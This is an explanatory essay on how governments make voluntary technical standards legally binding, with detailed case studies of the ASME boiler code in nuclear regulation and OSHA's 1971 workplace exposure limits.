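# Writing Voluntary Technical Standards and Frameworks into Binding Law

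## How a voluntary technical document becomes law

A technical standard is a written specification for how to make, test, label or operate something, such as how thick the wall of a pressure vessel should be or how a laboratory should measure the lead in a toy. A framework is looser, usually a list of practices for an organisation to work through. Engineers, companies and government institutes write thousands of these documents, and by default nobody has to follow them. Some become binding when a legislature or regulator names them in a statute or regulation. Governments have done this with documents on boilers, factory machinery, electrical wiring, offshore oil platforms and the computer networks of military suppliers. In the 2020s, legislators in Europe and the United States began doing it with documents about artificial intelligence.

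Committees of engineers revise their technical documents every few years, while a law stays the same until somebody amends it. Legislators can therefore require a practice before anyone knows whether it works, or keep requiring one that the engineers gave up long ago. How likely either mistake is, and how much harm it does, depends a good deal on the legal device that ties the law to the document.

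### Who writes standards, and why governments borrow them

In the United States, private non-profit bodies write most voluntary technical standards. They include ASTM International, which covers materials and consumer products, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the National Fire Protection Association. Under each body's rules, committees of manufacturers, buyers, academics and officials debate a text until most members accept it. The resulting document is called a consensus standard, and it stays voluntary until a law or contract requires it. The Penn Program on Regulation (2022), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that such documents influence products and industrial practice even without legal force.

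A standards committee qualifies with the federal government only if it meets the definition in Circular A-119, a standing instruction to federal agencies from the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB (2016) lists five attributes. The process must be open to interested parties, no single interest may dominate it, members must have proper notice and time to review drafts, there must be a route of appeal, and the outcome must rest on consensus, meaning "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". Emily Bremer recounts the history behind these conditions in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*: critics in the 1970s complained that industry wrote its standards in secret, and the standards bodies opened up their committees when threatened with mandatory regulation.

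Governments borrow these texts because they would struggle to write them. Bremer was a lawyer at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and for her research she interviewed officials at twelve agencies. All of them said that without the private committees their agencies would lack the time, money and technical knowledge to do their job. These officials are not neutral judges of the arrangement, since their agencies get technical text that others pay to write. Bremer gives another reason for borrowing, which is that many firms already follow a standard when it becomes compulsory, so the new rule disrupts little and costs less to enforce. Making a standard compulsory may therefore change the behaviour only of firms that were not already following it, and their number varies from case to case.

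Congress turned the preference for borrowing into a statutory duty with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA). President Clinton signed it on 7 March 1996, according to *NTTAA Reports* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which coordinates federal standards policy. Under the Act and the Circular, agencies must use consensus standards instead of "government-unique" ones, written by the government for itself, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. The exception is wide because OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be ineffective, inefficient or more burdensome than another, and leaves the decision to the agency, which must then report its reasons. Agencies are to weigh, among other factors, how widely the market uses the standard and how far knowledge and technology have moved since its last revision.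 Those two factors come closest to a test of whether a practice is ready for law or already outdated, but OMB sets no threshold for either.

Agencies seldom report using the exception. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counts 83 government-unique standards in use where a voluntary one was available, excluding those of the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. The reasons tend to be specific to each case. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has its own bunk-bed rule because it wanted more protection against children getting trapped than the 1996 ASTM standard gave. For the labels on button-battery packages, its staff reviewed fourteen existing standards and found that none met a new statute on its own. By comparison, federal regulations incorporated private standards in more than 17,000 places as of January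 2018, according to a NIST database cited in Bremer's *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*. The database counts citations, so a popular standard appears many times.

### Five routes to legal force

The strongest link between a law and an outside document is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation names the document, without reprinting it, and makes it compulsory. A firm that ignores the document breaks the regulation itself and faces the sanctions in the underlying statute, which may be a fine, an order to stop work or the loss of a licence.

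A presumption of conformity gives firms more choice. Legislators write a general requirement, such as that a machine must be safe, and officials then cite a standard that matches it. A firm that follows the standard is presumed to have met the requirement unless an authority shows otherwise. The European Union uses this approach for its harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request. A firm may lawfully ignore the standard, but it must then prove with its own evidence that the machine is safe, and it risks an authority disagreeing and taking the machine off the market.

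A safe harbour statute gives those who follow a named framework protection from liability, but obliges nobody to follow it. Ignoring the framework may make no difference to a company unless a customer sues or a prosecutor pursues it, in which case it must defend itself without that protection.

A buyer, often a government department, can make a voluntary document binding on a supplier by writing it into a purchase contract. A supplier that signs and then ignores the document is in breach, and can lose the payment, the contract and its chance at the next one. A supplier that falsely certifies to the US government that it complies can also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The clause binds only those who sign, so a company that does not want the work can ignore the document at no risk.

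The loosest approach is to require a company to write its own framework for managing some risk, publish it and follow it. The company can face enforcement if it publishes nothing or departs from what it published. Because the company chooses most of the content, it can make a violation less likely by promising little.

This ranking is based on how firmly the law binds an ordinary firm to a text that somebody else wrote. It is rough because, for a supplier with a single customer, a clause in that customer's contract can matter more than any regulation.

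### Fixing the means, the result or the planning

The route into law determines how strongly a document binds people. Lawyers separately sort rules into three types by what they require. For a tank that holds flammable liquid, a prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as steel walls ten millimetres thick. A performance-based rule specifies the result. It might require the tank to hold one and a half times its working pressure without leaking, and let the builder use any material that passes the test. A management-based rule specifies a planning process, in which the operator must work out how the tank could fail, write down precautions, train the staff in them and review the plan every year.

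Prescriptive, performance and planning requirements differ in how easy they are to check and how well they survive new technology. Anyone with a gauge can check that a wall is ten millimetres thick, but that figure becomes outdated when someone invents a better alloy. A required pressure test allows for the new alloy, provided that engineers have a test that really measures safety. In a young field they often have none. A duty to plan survives almost any change in technology, but it is far easier for an inspector to see that a plan exists than to judge whether it is any good. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. It also concedes that many documents mix required results with prescribed methods, so an agency that adopts a whole standard will often adopt some prescribed methods too.

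### Incorporation step by step

Federal agencies publish their rules in the Federal Register, a daily government gazette, and then in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which arranges them by subject. Bremer notes that Congress introduced this system in 1935 in response to a Supreme Court case about an agency that had tried to enforce regulations that did not exist. An agency still cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. The Office of the Federal Register informally estimates that printing every borrowed document would make the code six or seven times as long. So in 1966 Congress allowed outside material to count as published if the people affected can reasonably obtain it and the Director of the Federal Register approves the reference. The conditions are in part 51 of title 1 of the code, the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by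 Reference* (2018), and the procedure is as follows.

1. The agency picks a standard and one dated edition of it. The choice is the agency's alone. In the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), a guide for rule-writers, the Office's lawyers decline to advise on it.
2. The agency publishes a proposed rule, with a preamble that summarises the standard and explains how interested people can obtain it. The Office checks this informally and sends the proposal back if the explanation is missing.
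3. The public comments, and the agency settles the final text.
4. At least 20 working days before it submits the final rule for publication, the agency asks the Director in writing for formal approval. It supplies a complete copy of the standard and a draft rule that gives the title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number.
5. The Director answers within 20 working days of receiving a complete request. The Office does not offer a faster track.
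6. The agency publishes the final rule. Once the rule takes effect, the law treats the standard as if the government had printed every word of it in the code.

If an agency skips the approval, the standard does not become part of the rule, and the Office of the Federal Register warns that this is true even if the reference is published unnoticed in the Federal Register. In 1977, a federal appeals court refused to treat an Environmental Protection Agency document as part of the agency's regulations because the agency had not obtained the approval.

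The check covers only form, though. When Bremer did her research, three people in the Office handled every request along with their other duties. They asked whether the public could find and use the document. Most standards bodies sell their texts, and whether people should have to pay to read the law is a long-running dispute. The agency, not the Office, judges whether the engineering is sound and the practice mature.

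Even after approval, it can be unclear how much of a document is binding. Committees writing for voluntary users often use "should" rather than "shall", and a regulation that requires firms to follow such a text may be unenforceable. A standard may also cite other standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, once considered incorporating a fire-protection standard on combustible dust that called for compliance with 36 other standards, which themselves cited more. In Recommendation 2011-5, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), the Administrative Conference of the United States advises agencies to specify which portions of a document become mandatory and to explain the legal effect of any other documents it cites.

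### Why the reference stays with one edition

A static reference points to one dated edition, which stays the law until the agency amends its rule. A dynamic reference points to whatever edition is current, so the law changes when the standards body revises its text. Federal regulations must use static references because the Office of the Federal Register's rules limit each approval to a single edition.

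Bremer defends the ban on several grounds. People need to know what the law required on a given day. An agency that has examined one edition of a standard has not examined the next, which might be weaker. And a dynamic reference would let a rule change without the chance for public comment that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, ordinarily provides.

The deepest objection is about delegation. If an agency adopts in advance whatever a private committee may publish, the committee is making law, although nobody elected it and Congress gave the rulemaking power to the agency. A static reference passes no power to anyone, because the agency has read the text and adopted it as its own. OSHA has used this argument to explain why it cannot simply cite the latest edition of a standard. The argument rests on a constitutional doctrine that limits how far Congress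 and the agencies may hand over their authority, above all to private parties. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, to strike down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the rest.

Jonathan Siegel, the scholar whom Bremer cites for the delegation objection, writes only that dynamic incorporation "at least poses an issue". In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone-subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. The flat prohibition on dynamic incorporation comes from the gazette office's regulation, which Congress could override for any subject. Congress has partly done so for toys. A 2008 statute made ASTM's toy standard mandatory, and a revision takes effect 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission,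 unless the Commission finds within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. Revisions therefore become law by default, but a public body can veto them, which largely answers the delegation objection.

Canada went further in 2015, when Parliament amended the Statutory Instruments Act so that federal regulators may incorporate an outside document either as it stands on a particular date or as amended from time to time. Canadian lawyers call the second option ambulatory incorporation. The regulator must keep the document accessible, and a person who could not get access to it at the time of an alleged violation has a defence against punishment. Ambulatory incorporation lets regulators keep their rules current without amending them, but they may end up enforcing a text that none of them has examined.

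### A worked example

Suppose a US agency's rule for portable gas heaters cites the 2020 edition of a committee's safety standard. That edition calls for a mechanical valve that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out. In 2024 the committee revises the standard and replaces the valve with an electronic sensor, which reacts faster. One manufacturer redesigns its heaters to match the new edition.

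The rule still refers to the 2020 edition. The new heaters have no valve, so they do not comply with the law, however much safer they are. A rival that keeps building to the 2020 text does comply, though it may have trouble finding valves once suppliers stop making them.

How the agency treats the first manufacturer depends on whether it approves products before sale or inspects after the fact. An agency that approves products can follow the Coast Guard, whose marine equipment regulations contain an equivalence provision, a clause that lets a regulated party use another method if the party shows that it is at least as safe. The manufacturer would have to supply the evidence. An agency that inspects after the fact can follow OSHA, whose inspectors may record a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct or immediate bearing on safety. The manufacturer would then probably pay nothing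 but would still have a violation on its record. Bremer thinks this stigma is especially unfair where products built to the old edition are no longer for sale. Other agencies take no action against such firms, which is more lenient but harder for outsiders to see.

If the 2024 edition had kept the valve and added a tip-over switch, there would be no conflict, because a heater built to the new edition would also satisfy the old one. If the committee had instead dropped the valve to save money and put nothing in its place, the static reference would protect the public by keeping the valve compulsory. Under a dynamic reference of the Canadian kind, the 2024 edition as written would immediately make the sensor lawful and the rival's valves unlawful. A weakened edition would also become law before any official had read it.

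### Keeping references current

An agency can amend its rule to cite the new edition, but that ordinarily takes a new round of notice and public comment, and agencies with more urgent work put it off. When Bremer wrote, OSHA's regulations still cited crane standards from the 1960s.

In her interviews, Bremer found several ways that agencies cope with revised standards, none of which worked everywhere. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sends staff to the meetings of the body whose standards it incorporates, so that it can anticipate and influence revisions. The Coast Guard and others use direct final rulemaking, in which the agency publishes the updated rule immediately and it takes effect on a set date unless somebody files an adverse comment. This saves a good deal of time, but one objector can block it, and agencies whose statutes require extra procedure, such as OSHA, may not be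 able to use it. Leniency towards firms that follow a newer edition reduces the harm but leaves the outdated text in the code. Bremer warns against naming the standard only in guidance, although an agency can change guidance at will. Guidance does not bind, so the agency may be unable to punish anyone for ignoring it, and if firms treat it as binding anyway, the public has lost its chance to comment.

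She also found that agencies do not always want the new edition. Standards bodies tend to publish on a schedule, and a revision may change too little to be worth a rulemaking, or may loosen a requirement the agency wants to keep. OMB accepts a similar reason, that the new edition would raise compliance costs by more than its benefits justify. An old date in the code is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and judging whether there was neglect requires knowing what changed in the editions the agency passed over.

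In December 2011, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted Recommendation 2011-5, which is not binding. It urged agencies to set up internal procedures for tracking revisions, use direct final rules for uncontroversial updates, and publish the principles they use to excuse firms that follow a newer edition. It also repeated the warning about guidance. Bremer did the research for the recommendation, and its advice largely follows her findings, so the two count as one study, based mainly on officials' accounts of their own practice.

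The Conference's most ambitious proposal asked Congress to let anyone interested petition an agency to adopt a revised standard. The petition would have to identify the changes, explain why they serve the purpose of the rule, and give information on costs and benefits. The agency would invite comments. If it then found the update beneficial and consistent with that purpose, it could issue the rule without the usual further procedure. The people who want a revision, such as the standards body or firms already using the new text, would have to identify and explain it, and the government would still make the decision. OMB, which can instruct agencies but cannot change the statutes they work under, settled in 2016 for requiring them to review their incorporated standards periodically, and suggested doing so every three to five years.

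## The boiler and pressure vessel code, from state law to nuclear regulation

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. If the vessel tears open, much of the hot water flashes into steam at once, and the expansion can bring down a building. American engineers wrote rules to prevent this, states made the rules compulsory, and the federal government later applied rules derived from them to nuclear reactors. Committees of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) have revised the rules for more than a century, which provides a long record of how well law keeps up with a changing technical document.

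### Explosions and the first boiler laws

*Boiler Explosions*, an 1869 article in Scientific American, complained that the country inspected boilers on ships but hardly any of the far more numerous boilers on land. The writer believed that most states already had some law on the subject, but that it was so badly enforced that it had almost no effect.

Insurers did more at first to make boilers safe. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* in the worst maritime disaster in American history. The company also inspected boilers, and Design World, an engineering magazine, credits its inspectors with setting high standards for construction. ASME was founded in 1880. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, the founders mainly wanted to exchange technical information and socialize, and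 the story that they met to deal with unsafe boilers is a legend. ASME soon published a voluntary code for testing boilers.

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The four-storey wooden building collapsed and caught fire with workers trapped inside, killing 58 people and injuring 150. Investigators blamed a hidden crack in a lap seam, a joint where rivets hold together the overlapping edges of a rolled plate. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so each rise in pressure bends the metal along the joint, and a crack can grow there over many years. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of antique machinery, careful operation does not prevent these cracks, and tapping the plates with a hammer does not reliably find them.

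Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 and made its construction rules compulsory. Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Manufacturers who sold boilers nationally had reason to fear that each state would set different rules, and in 1911 ASME appointed a committee to write a common set. ASME published its first boiler code, the 1914 edition, in 1915. It could not enforce the code, but one state after another adopted it as law, which allowed manufacturers to sell the same design in many states.

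### How much of the improvement belongs to the code

Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that the Hartford company had counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had 47 of them, more than any other kind of business. ASME gives a lower count of 159 explosions for the same year.

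Comparing these totals with later ones is much harder. Around 1999, *Maintaining Boilers for Safety*, an article in ACHR News, a trade paper for heating engineers, reported more than 21,000 boiler and pressure vessel accidents since 1990. That is over 2,000 a year, more than ten times the 1880 total, after eight decades of the code. But the later figure includes vessels other than boilers and accidents other than explosions, and the country had far more of this equipment by then. A fair comparison would need explosions per boiler in use, counted the same way before and after 1914, and ideally split between states that had adopted the code and states that had not. Disasters on the scale of Brockton have become rare, so the danger from each boiler has very probably fallen a long way, but these counts cannot measure the fall or show how much of it was due to the code.

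The ASME code's best claim to credit is its ban on lap seams in larger boilers. If inspectors could not find the cracks in these seams, the remedy was to stop building boilers with them. Better steel and the later change from rivets to welding would have eliminated most lap seams eventually, but the law removed them sooner and kept manufacturers from using them to save money.

Other explosions had causes that no construction rule could address. In December 1910, three years after the state created its board, a second-hand locomotive boiler exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, and killed 17 people. A state inspector had approved the boiler that spring for 70 pounds per square inch. The pressure gauge was faulty, and the pressure rose beyond what the boiler could withstand.

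The National Board, the association of American boiler inspectors, notes that inspectors find far more violations than there are accidents, and argues that inspection therefore prevents accidents. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody knows how many of the violations would have led to an explosion. Still, Hartford's inspectors were at work almost fifty years before the code existed, so they must have contributed to the improvement. The code then gave inspectors, insurers and manufacturers a single text to check a boiler against. Without inspection, the code might have been neglected, as the state laws of 1869 were.

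### How the nuclear rule adopts the code

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, incorporates parts of two ASME codes into its regulations through section 50.55a of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The first is the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, whose Section III covers the design and construction of nuclear components and whose Section XI covers their inspection once the plant is running. The second, the Operation and Maintenance Code, covers the testing of components in service. According to the NRC's final rule *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Code Cases and Update Frequency* (2024), each provision that section 50.55a mandates is a legally binding requirement.

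The references are static, but the regulation names many editions. According to a proposed rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), the current list for Section III covers the editions from 1963 to 2021, with their addenda. Old editions stay on the list because plants built to them are still running. The date of a plant's construction permit determines which edition applies to its construction, and the owner never has to switch to a later one. For inspection, the owner must move to a newer edition from time to time. A reactor vessel designed to an edition from the 1970s may therefore be inspected under one from the 2010s. This division is sensible because an owner cannot rebuild a reactor vessel every few years but can use better methods to look for cracks in it.

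The NRC examines each new edition in three steps. First, its engineers sit on the ASME committees and join the technical debates over the draft. They then review the changes and the reasons for them with other NRC specialists. Finally, NRC managers approve a position on each provision, and the agency puts the edition out for public comment as a proposed rule.

### Conditions where the agency disagrees

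If NRC engineers lose an argument on an ASME committee, where the companies that run nuclear plants also have seats, the NRC can still adopt the edition and attach a condition to the disputed provision. Some conditions set a higher safety standard than ASME's, while others exempt plants from provisions that research or experience has shown to be needlessly strict, according to the preamble to the 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026). Since 1999 the agency's commissioners have required staff to identify and justify every part of a standard that a rule leaves out.

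Editions before 2023 let plants fix a leaking pipe with a mechanical clamp, except on several kinds of piping, including Class 1 piping, the most safety-critical class, and pipes more than six inches across. ASME removed these prohibitions in the 2023 edition. It dropped the six-inch limit because the NRC had once approved a clamp on a larger pipe. The NRC replied that the larger pipe was a discharge line whose failure would not have stopped the system from removing heat, and that one approval did not justify clamps on any number of joints. It proposed conditions that would keep the old prohibitions in force. In the same proposal, it objected to a new note that would let owners discard X-ray films of welds once the images had decayed. It would require owners to copy the films first, digitally if they liked, and keep the copies for as long as the originals had to be kept.

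The NRC can also drop conditions. In the late 1990s ASME began letting certain inspection staff renew their certification every five years instead of every three. The NRC had little confidence in the quality of those qualifications at the time, and in 2002 it added a condition that kept the limit at three years. In August 2024 ASME wrote to the NRC, arguing that the condition should be dropped because compulsory hands-on practice had kept inspectors proficient and five-year renewal had worked in other industries and abroad. The NRC now agrees and has proposed to remove it. Another condition, on underwater welding, will not apply to the 2023 edition because ASME added equivalent provisions to its text. In both cases, a condition let the NRC hold back a practice it thought unready, or supply something it thought missing, without rejecting the whole edition.

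### Code Cases and other alternatives

ASME also publishes Code Cases, short documents that let users meet a particular provision of the code in a different way. A committee usually writes one because a user has asked for it, for example to allow a new alloy or repair method. Publication by ASME alone does not permit a plant to use a Code Case. The NRC reviews the case and, if satisfied, lists it in a regulatory guide, with any conditions it thinks necessary. Another guide lists the cases it has refused to approve for general use.

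Regulatory guides are normally only advice. But the NRC incorporates the guides that approve Code Cases into section 50.55a by reference, naming the revision of each, so the approvals have the force of law. Plants do not have to use Code Cases, but a plant that uses one must follow it completely or ask permission to depart from it.

A plant can also propose its own alternative under paragraph (z) of the regulation, an equivalence provision that also covers hardship. The owner must show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the rule would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating gain in safety. The NRC must approve the alternative before the plant uses it. The hardship ground matters for old plants, where inspecting a hard-to-reach weld may expose workers to radiation and yield little information.

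Paragraph (z) lets plants seek alternatives to only some of the requirements in section 50.55a. In July 2026, as part of a wider overhaul of reactor licensing, the NRC proposed extending it to more of them. The agency's reason, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, is that plants would need fewer formal exemptions. The change would also make the code's authority depend more on the judgment of the engineers who review the requests.

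### One Code Case from ASME to a plant

Section XI divides the life of a plant into inspection intervals, normally of ten years, and the owner must complete a set programme of examinations in each. Code Case N-921 allows twelve-year intervals. On 22 December 2021, ASME wrote to the NRC asking it to include N-921 in a rule it was already preparing. The NRC agreed to consider it, proposed the rule, took comments, and published the final version on 17 July 2024. N-921 became lawful to use on 16 August 2024, almost 32 months after ASME's letter.

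Even then, many plants could not use the case. The NRC limited it to plants that inspect under the 2017 edition or later. After reading the public comments, it also required them to begin using the case at the start of a new interval, because a change halfway through would disrupt examination schedules and earlier permissions that assumed ten years. A plant that began a ten-year interval in January 2024 would therefore have to wait until January 2034, twelve years after the letter, unless it obtained an exemption.

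The NRC has since introduced a faster process, only for Code Cases that are uncontroversial and need no conditions. The first rule of this kind, *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025), was a direct final rule, with no separate proposal stage. It dealt with two Code Cases, N-788-2 and N-939, which ASME had raised in a letter of 18 October 2024, and it took effect on 26 January 2026, about fifteen months after the letter. N-921 needed conditions, so it would still have to go through the slower process.

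### How old an edition can be

Until 2024, an owner had to update its inspection and testing programmes every ten years to the latest edition that the NRC had adopted by a cut-off date. The cut-off fell up to 18 months before the new interval began, to give the owner time to rewrite its procedures.

The July 2024 rule lets owners keep an edition for two consecutive intervals if it is the 2017 edition or later. Two intervals last 20 years, or 24 for a plant that uses the longer intervals, and the NRC does not intend any plant to keep an edition for more than 25. Owners may still adopt a newer edition at the start of any interval without asking permission. The NRC estimated that the whole rule, including its Code Cases, would save the industry and the agency between $45.6 million and $56.2 million, depending on the discount rate applied to future savings.

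The regulation changes far more often than a plant has to. ASME issues a new edition of the boiler code every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the 2019 edition in October 2022 and made the 2021 edition effective on 30 September 2024. It proposed to adopt the 2023 edition in February 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 20 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Each edition has taken three years or more to become law, and ASME has usually published another by then.

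Together, these delays mean that a plant that began a new interval in July 2026 under the 2021 edition, and used two twelve-year intervals, could keep that edition until July 2050, when the text would be 29 years old. Keeping a text that long would be reckless in a young field, but it is easier to defend here because, as the Federal Register preamble notes, new editions do not significantly change the code's approach. The NRC can also amend the regulation to withdraw an approved Code Case if experience shows that it is unsafe. The 2024 change rests on a judgment that reactor inspection has matured enough for most revisions to wait. If plants begin to age in ways that the 2017 edition did not foresee, the NRC will have to notice and act, because it can no longer rely on the regular update to bring in new requirements.

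### Why the arrangement works, and what it needs

A three-year delay is short by the standards of American regulation, as OSHA's crane standards from the 1960s show. Much of the difference comes from ASME's standing committee, which maintains one text permanently, so there is always a next edition with a known date. NRC engineers help write that edition, so they do not have to start from nothing when it arrives. Bremer found that agencies in this position have sometimes asked a committee to take up a new problem and update its standard. The NRC also routinely follows each edition with a rule, so it does not have to decide each time whether updating is worthwhile.

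Engineers who help write a standard and then advise on adopting it may defend their own work. The dispute over clamps suggests that the agency can still say no.

A more serious objection is that few regulators could afford to copy this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs specialists in welding, metal fatigue and ultrasonic testing who can debate the industry's best engineers as equals, on several committees, for decades. By law, it recovers approximately all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, through fees on the companies it regulates. A typical safety agency depends on money from the legislature and may oversee millions of small firms that could never pay such fees. The NRC's estimate for adopting the 2023 edition includes only $260,000 for putting the rule into effect, because the engineers are already on the payroll. Poorer agencies could more easily borrow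 the direct final rule, or a provision like paragraph (z), under which the applicant must produce the evidence.

Money and expertise alone do not keep an incorporated standard up to date. Section 50.55a also incorporates IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on the design of reactor safety systems. The NRC adopted the 1991 edition in 1999 and had still not replaced it in September 2026, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed a final rule adopting the 2018 edition as due on 30 October. In the meantime, the NRC had adopted successive editions of the boiler code with the same funding.

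## Workplace safety standards adopted in the United States in 1971

In a few months of 1971, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted many of the voluntary standards it has made binding, and many of those texts are still law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, studies each new edition of the boiler code and usually adopts it after about three years.

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 to protect employees in almost every private business. The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had no rules to enforce, and writing them from scratch for every kind of workplace would have taken decades. Private committees and other parts of the government had already written many standards, so Section 6(a) of the Act required the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, to adopt them as binding rules.

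### The two-year window

The section, whose text appears in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required the Secretary to adopt "any national consensus standard, and any established Federal standard" within two years, unless the Secretary determined that a standard would not improve safety or health for particular employees. Where two standards conflicted, the Secretary had to choose the more protective one. During those two years, the Secretary could adopt these standards without publishing a proposal, inviting comments or holding a hearing.

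Congress could justify skipping these steps because the Act counted a text as a consensus standard only if a nationally recognised body had considered diverse views on it and the people affected had substantially agreed. In theory, employers had already had a say in these standards. An established federal standard was one that the government already applied to some groups, such as companies with federal contracts.

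The Occupational Safety and Health Act took effect on 28 April 1971. According to *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company* (1978), a Third Circuit decision about cranes, the Secretary of Labor published the first standards one month later and they came into force on 27 August. The consensus standards among them came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose standards cover subjects from ladders to protective footwear, and from the National Fire Protection Association.

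### How a 1968 list became the law on toxic air

The 1971 rules included about 425 permissible exposure limits. Each is the highest concentration of a substance that an employer may allow in the air its workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour day. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced the limits' origin in its 1992 opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*.

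Most of the exposure limits OSHA adopted in 1971 began as recommendations from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of specialists who work in government agencies and universities. The government had already made the association's 1968 list binding on federal contractors under the Walsh-Healey Act, which regulates their working conditions. That made the list an established federal standard, so OSHA could extend it to employers in general without it having to qualify as a consensus standard. OSHA took a smaller group of limits from the American Standards Association, now called ANSI.

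In August 1971 OSHA printed the exposure limits in its own tables instead of citing the ACGIH publication, according to *Senco Products, Inc.*, a decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations. This was copying rather than incorporation by reference, but it had the same effect as a static reference to the 1968 edition.

ACGIH never meant its threshold limit values to serve as law. It revises them every year and considers only health, not whether a factory could meet them or at what cost. According to OSHA, ACGIH does not believe that anyone should adopt them as standards without analysing those questions separately. OSHA had no time for that analysis in 1971, and section 6(a) did not require it.

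After the two years ended, OSHA had to use section 6(b) to add or change a limit. It may first consult an advisory committee. It must then publish a proposal, allow 30 days for comments, and hold a public hearing if an objector asks for one. The Act's maximum periods for these steps total about fifteen months, not counting the hearing. But Congress also told courts to check that substantial evidence supports each standard, a stricter test than most agencies face. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit and required the agency to show, before it sets a permanent health standard, that workers face a significant risk at current exposures. OSHA must also show that each affected industry can meet the new limit and afford it.

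By 1988 OSHA had issued standards for 24 individual substances. At that rate, revising its roughly 400 existing limits would have taken nearly three centuries.

### The attempt to revise 428 limits at once

OSHA tried to solve the problem by putting 428 substances into one rule, which it proposed in June 1988 and published in final form in January 1989. The rule lowered 212 limits, set limits for 164 substances that had none, and left 52 unchanged. About nine in ten of the final limits matched the current ACGIH recommendations, so the rule largely amounted to replacing an old edition of a standard with a new one. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

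Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had grouped too many substances together on too little evidence. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, also sued because it considered many limits too weak. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with both that OSHA had not adequately supported its limits. It allowed the agency to handle many substances in one proceeding and to rely on ACGIH as it would on any consultant, but required separate evidence and an explanation for each limit.

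OSHA's case for some of its limits had embarrassing gaps. It had cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford a lower limit for perchloroethylene, the solvent they clean with, it had compared their costs with the sales and profits of all "personal services", a category that also includes funeral homes, barbers and photographers. It had also set a limit for carbon tetrachloride that it estimated would still result in 3.7 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed over a working life, saying it lacked the time and resources for a closer analysis.

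The court threw out the whole rule, including limits that nobody had challenged. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the result was extreme, and that the unchallenged limits should have stayed. The judges accepted that OSHA's method might have been the only practical way to update the limits, but wrote that in that case it was up to Congress to change the Act.

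The court's demands are reasonable for a new rule, but striking down the 1989 limits restored the 1971 limits, which had never met those demands either. Section 6(a) had let OSHA adopt the 1971 limits without showing a significant risk or that any industry could comply. To replace one of them under section 6(b), as the courts read it, OSHA must show both with a full record that can survive a lawsuit from either side, which makes correcting a limit very hard.

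### The limits that remain

OSHA now describes many of its exposure limits as "outdated and inadequate". Since 1970 it has issued complete standards with new limits for only 16 substances or groups of substances.

Recommended exposure limits have moved well away from some legal limits. For toluene, a solvent in paints and glues, the legal limit is 200 parts per million (ppm), which OSHA took in 1971 from a 1967 consensus standard. According to OSHA's *Occupational Exposure Limits*, ACGIH has recommended 20 ppm since 2006, to protect against slight changes in colour vision and a possible risk of miscarriage. For n-hexane, another solvent, which damages nerves in people and laboratory animals, OSHA's *Hexane (n-Hexane)* gives a legal limit of 500 ppm and an ACGIH value of 50 ppm. A 1989 rule would have cut the legal limit to 50 ppm, according to the passage reproduced in *n-Hexane*, from NIOSH,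 the federal institute that researches workplace hazards. For carbon disulfide, OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* lists a legal limit of 20 ppm and a NIOSH recommendation of 1 ppm. Many of the legal limits in that table still carry the names of the consensus standards they came from, which date from 1966 to 1971.

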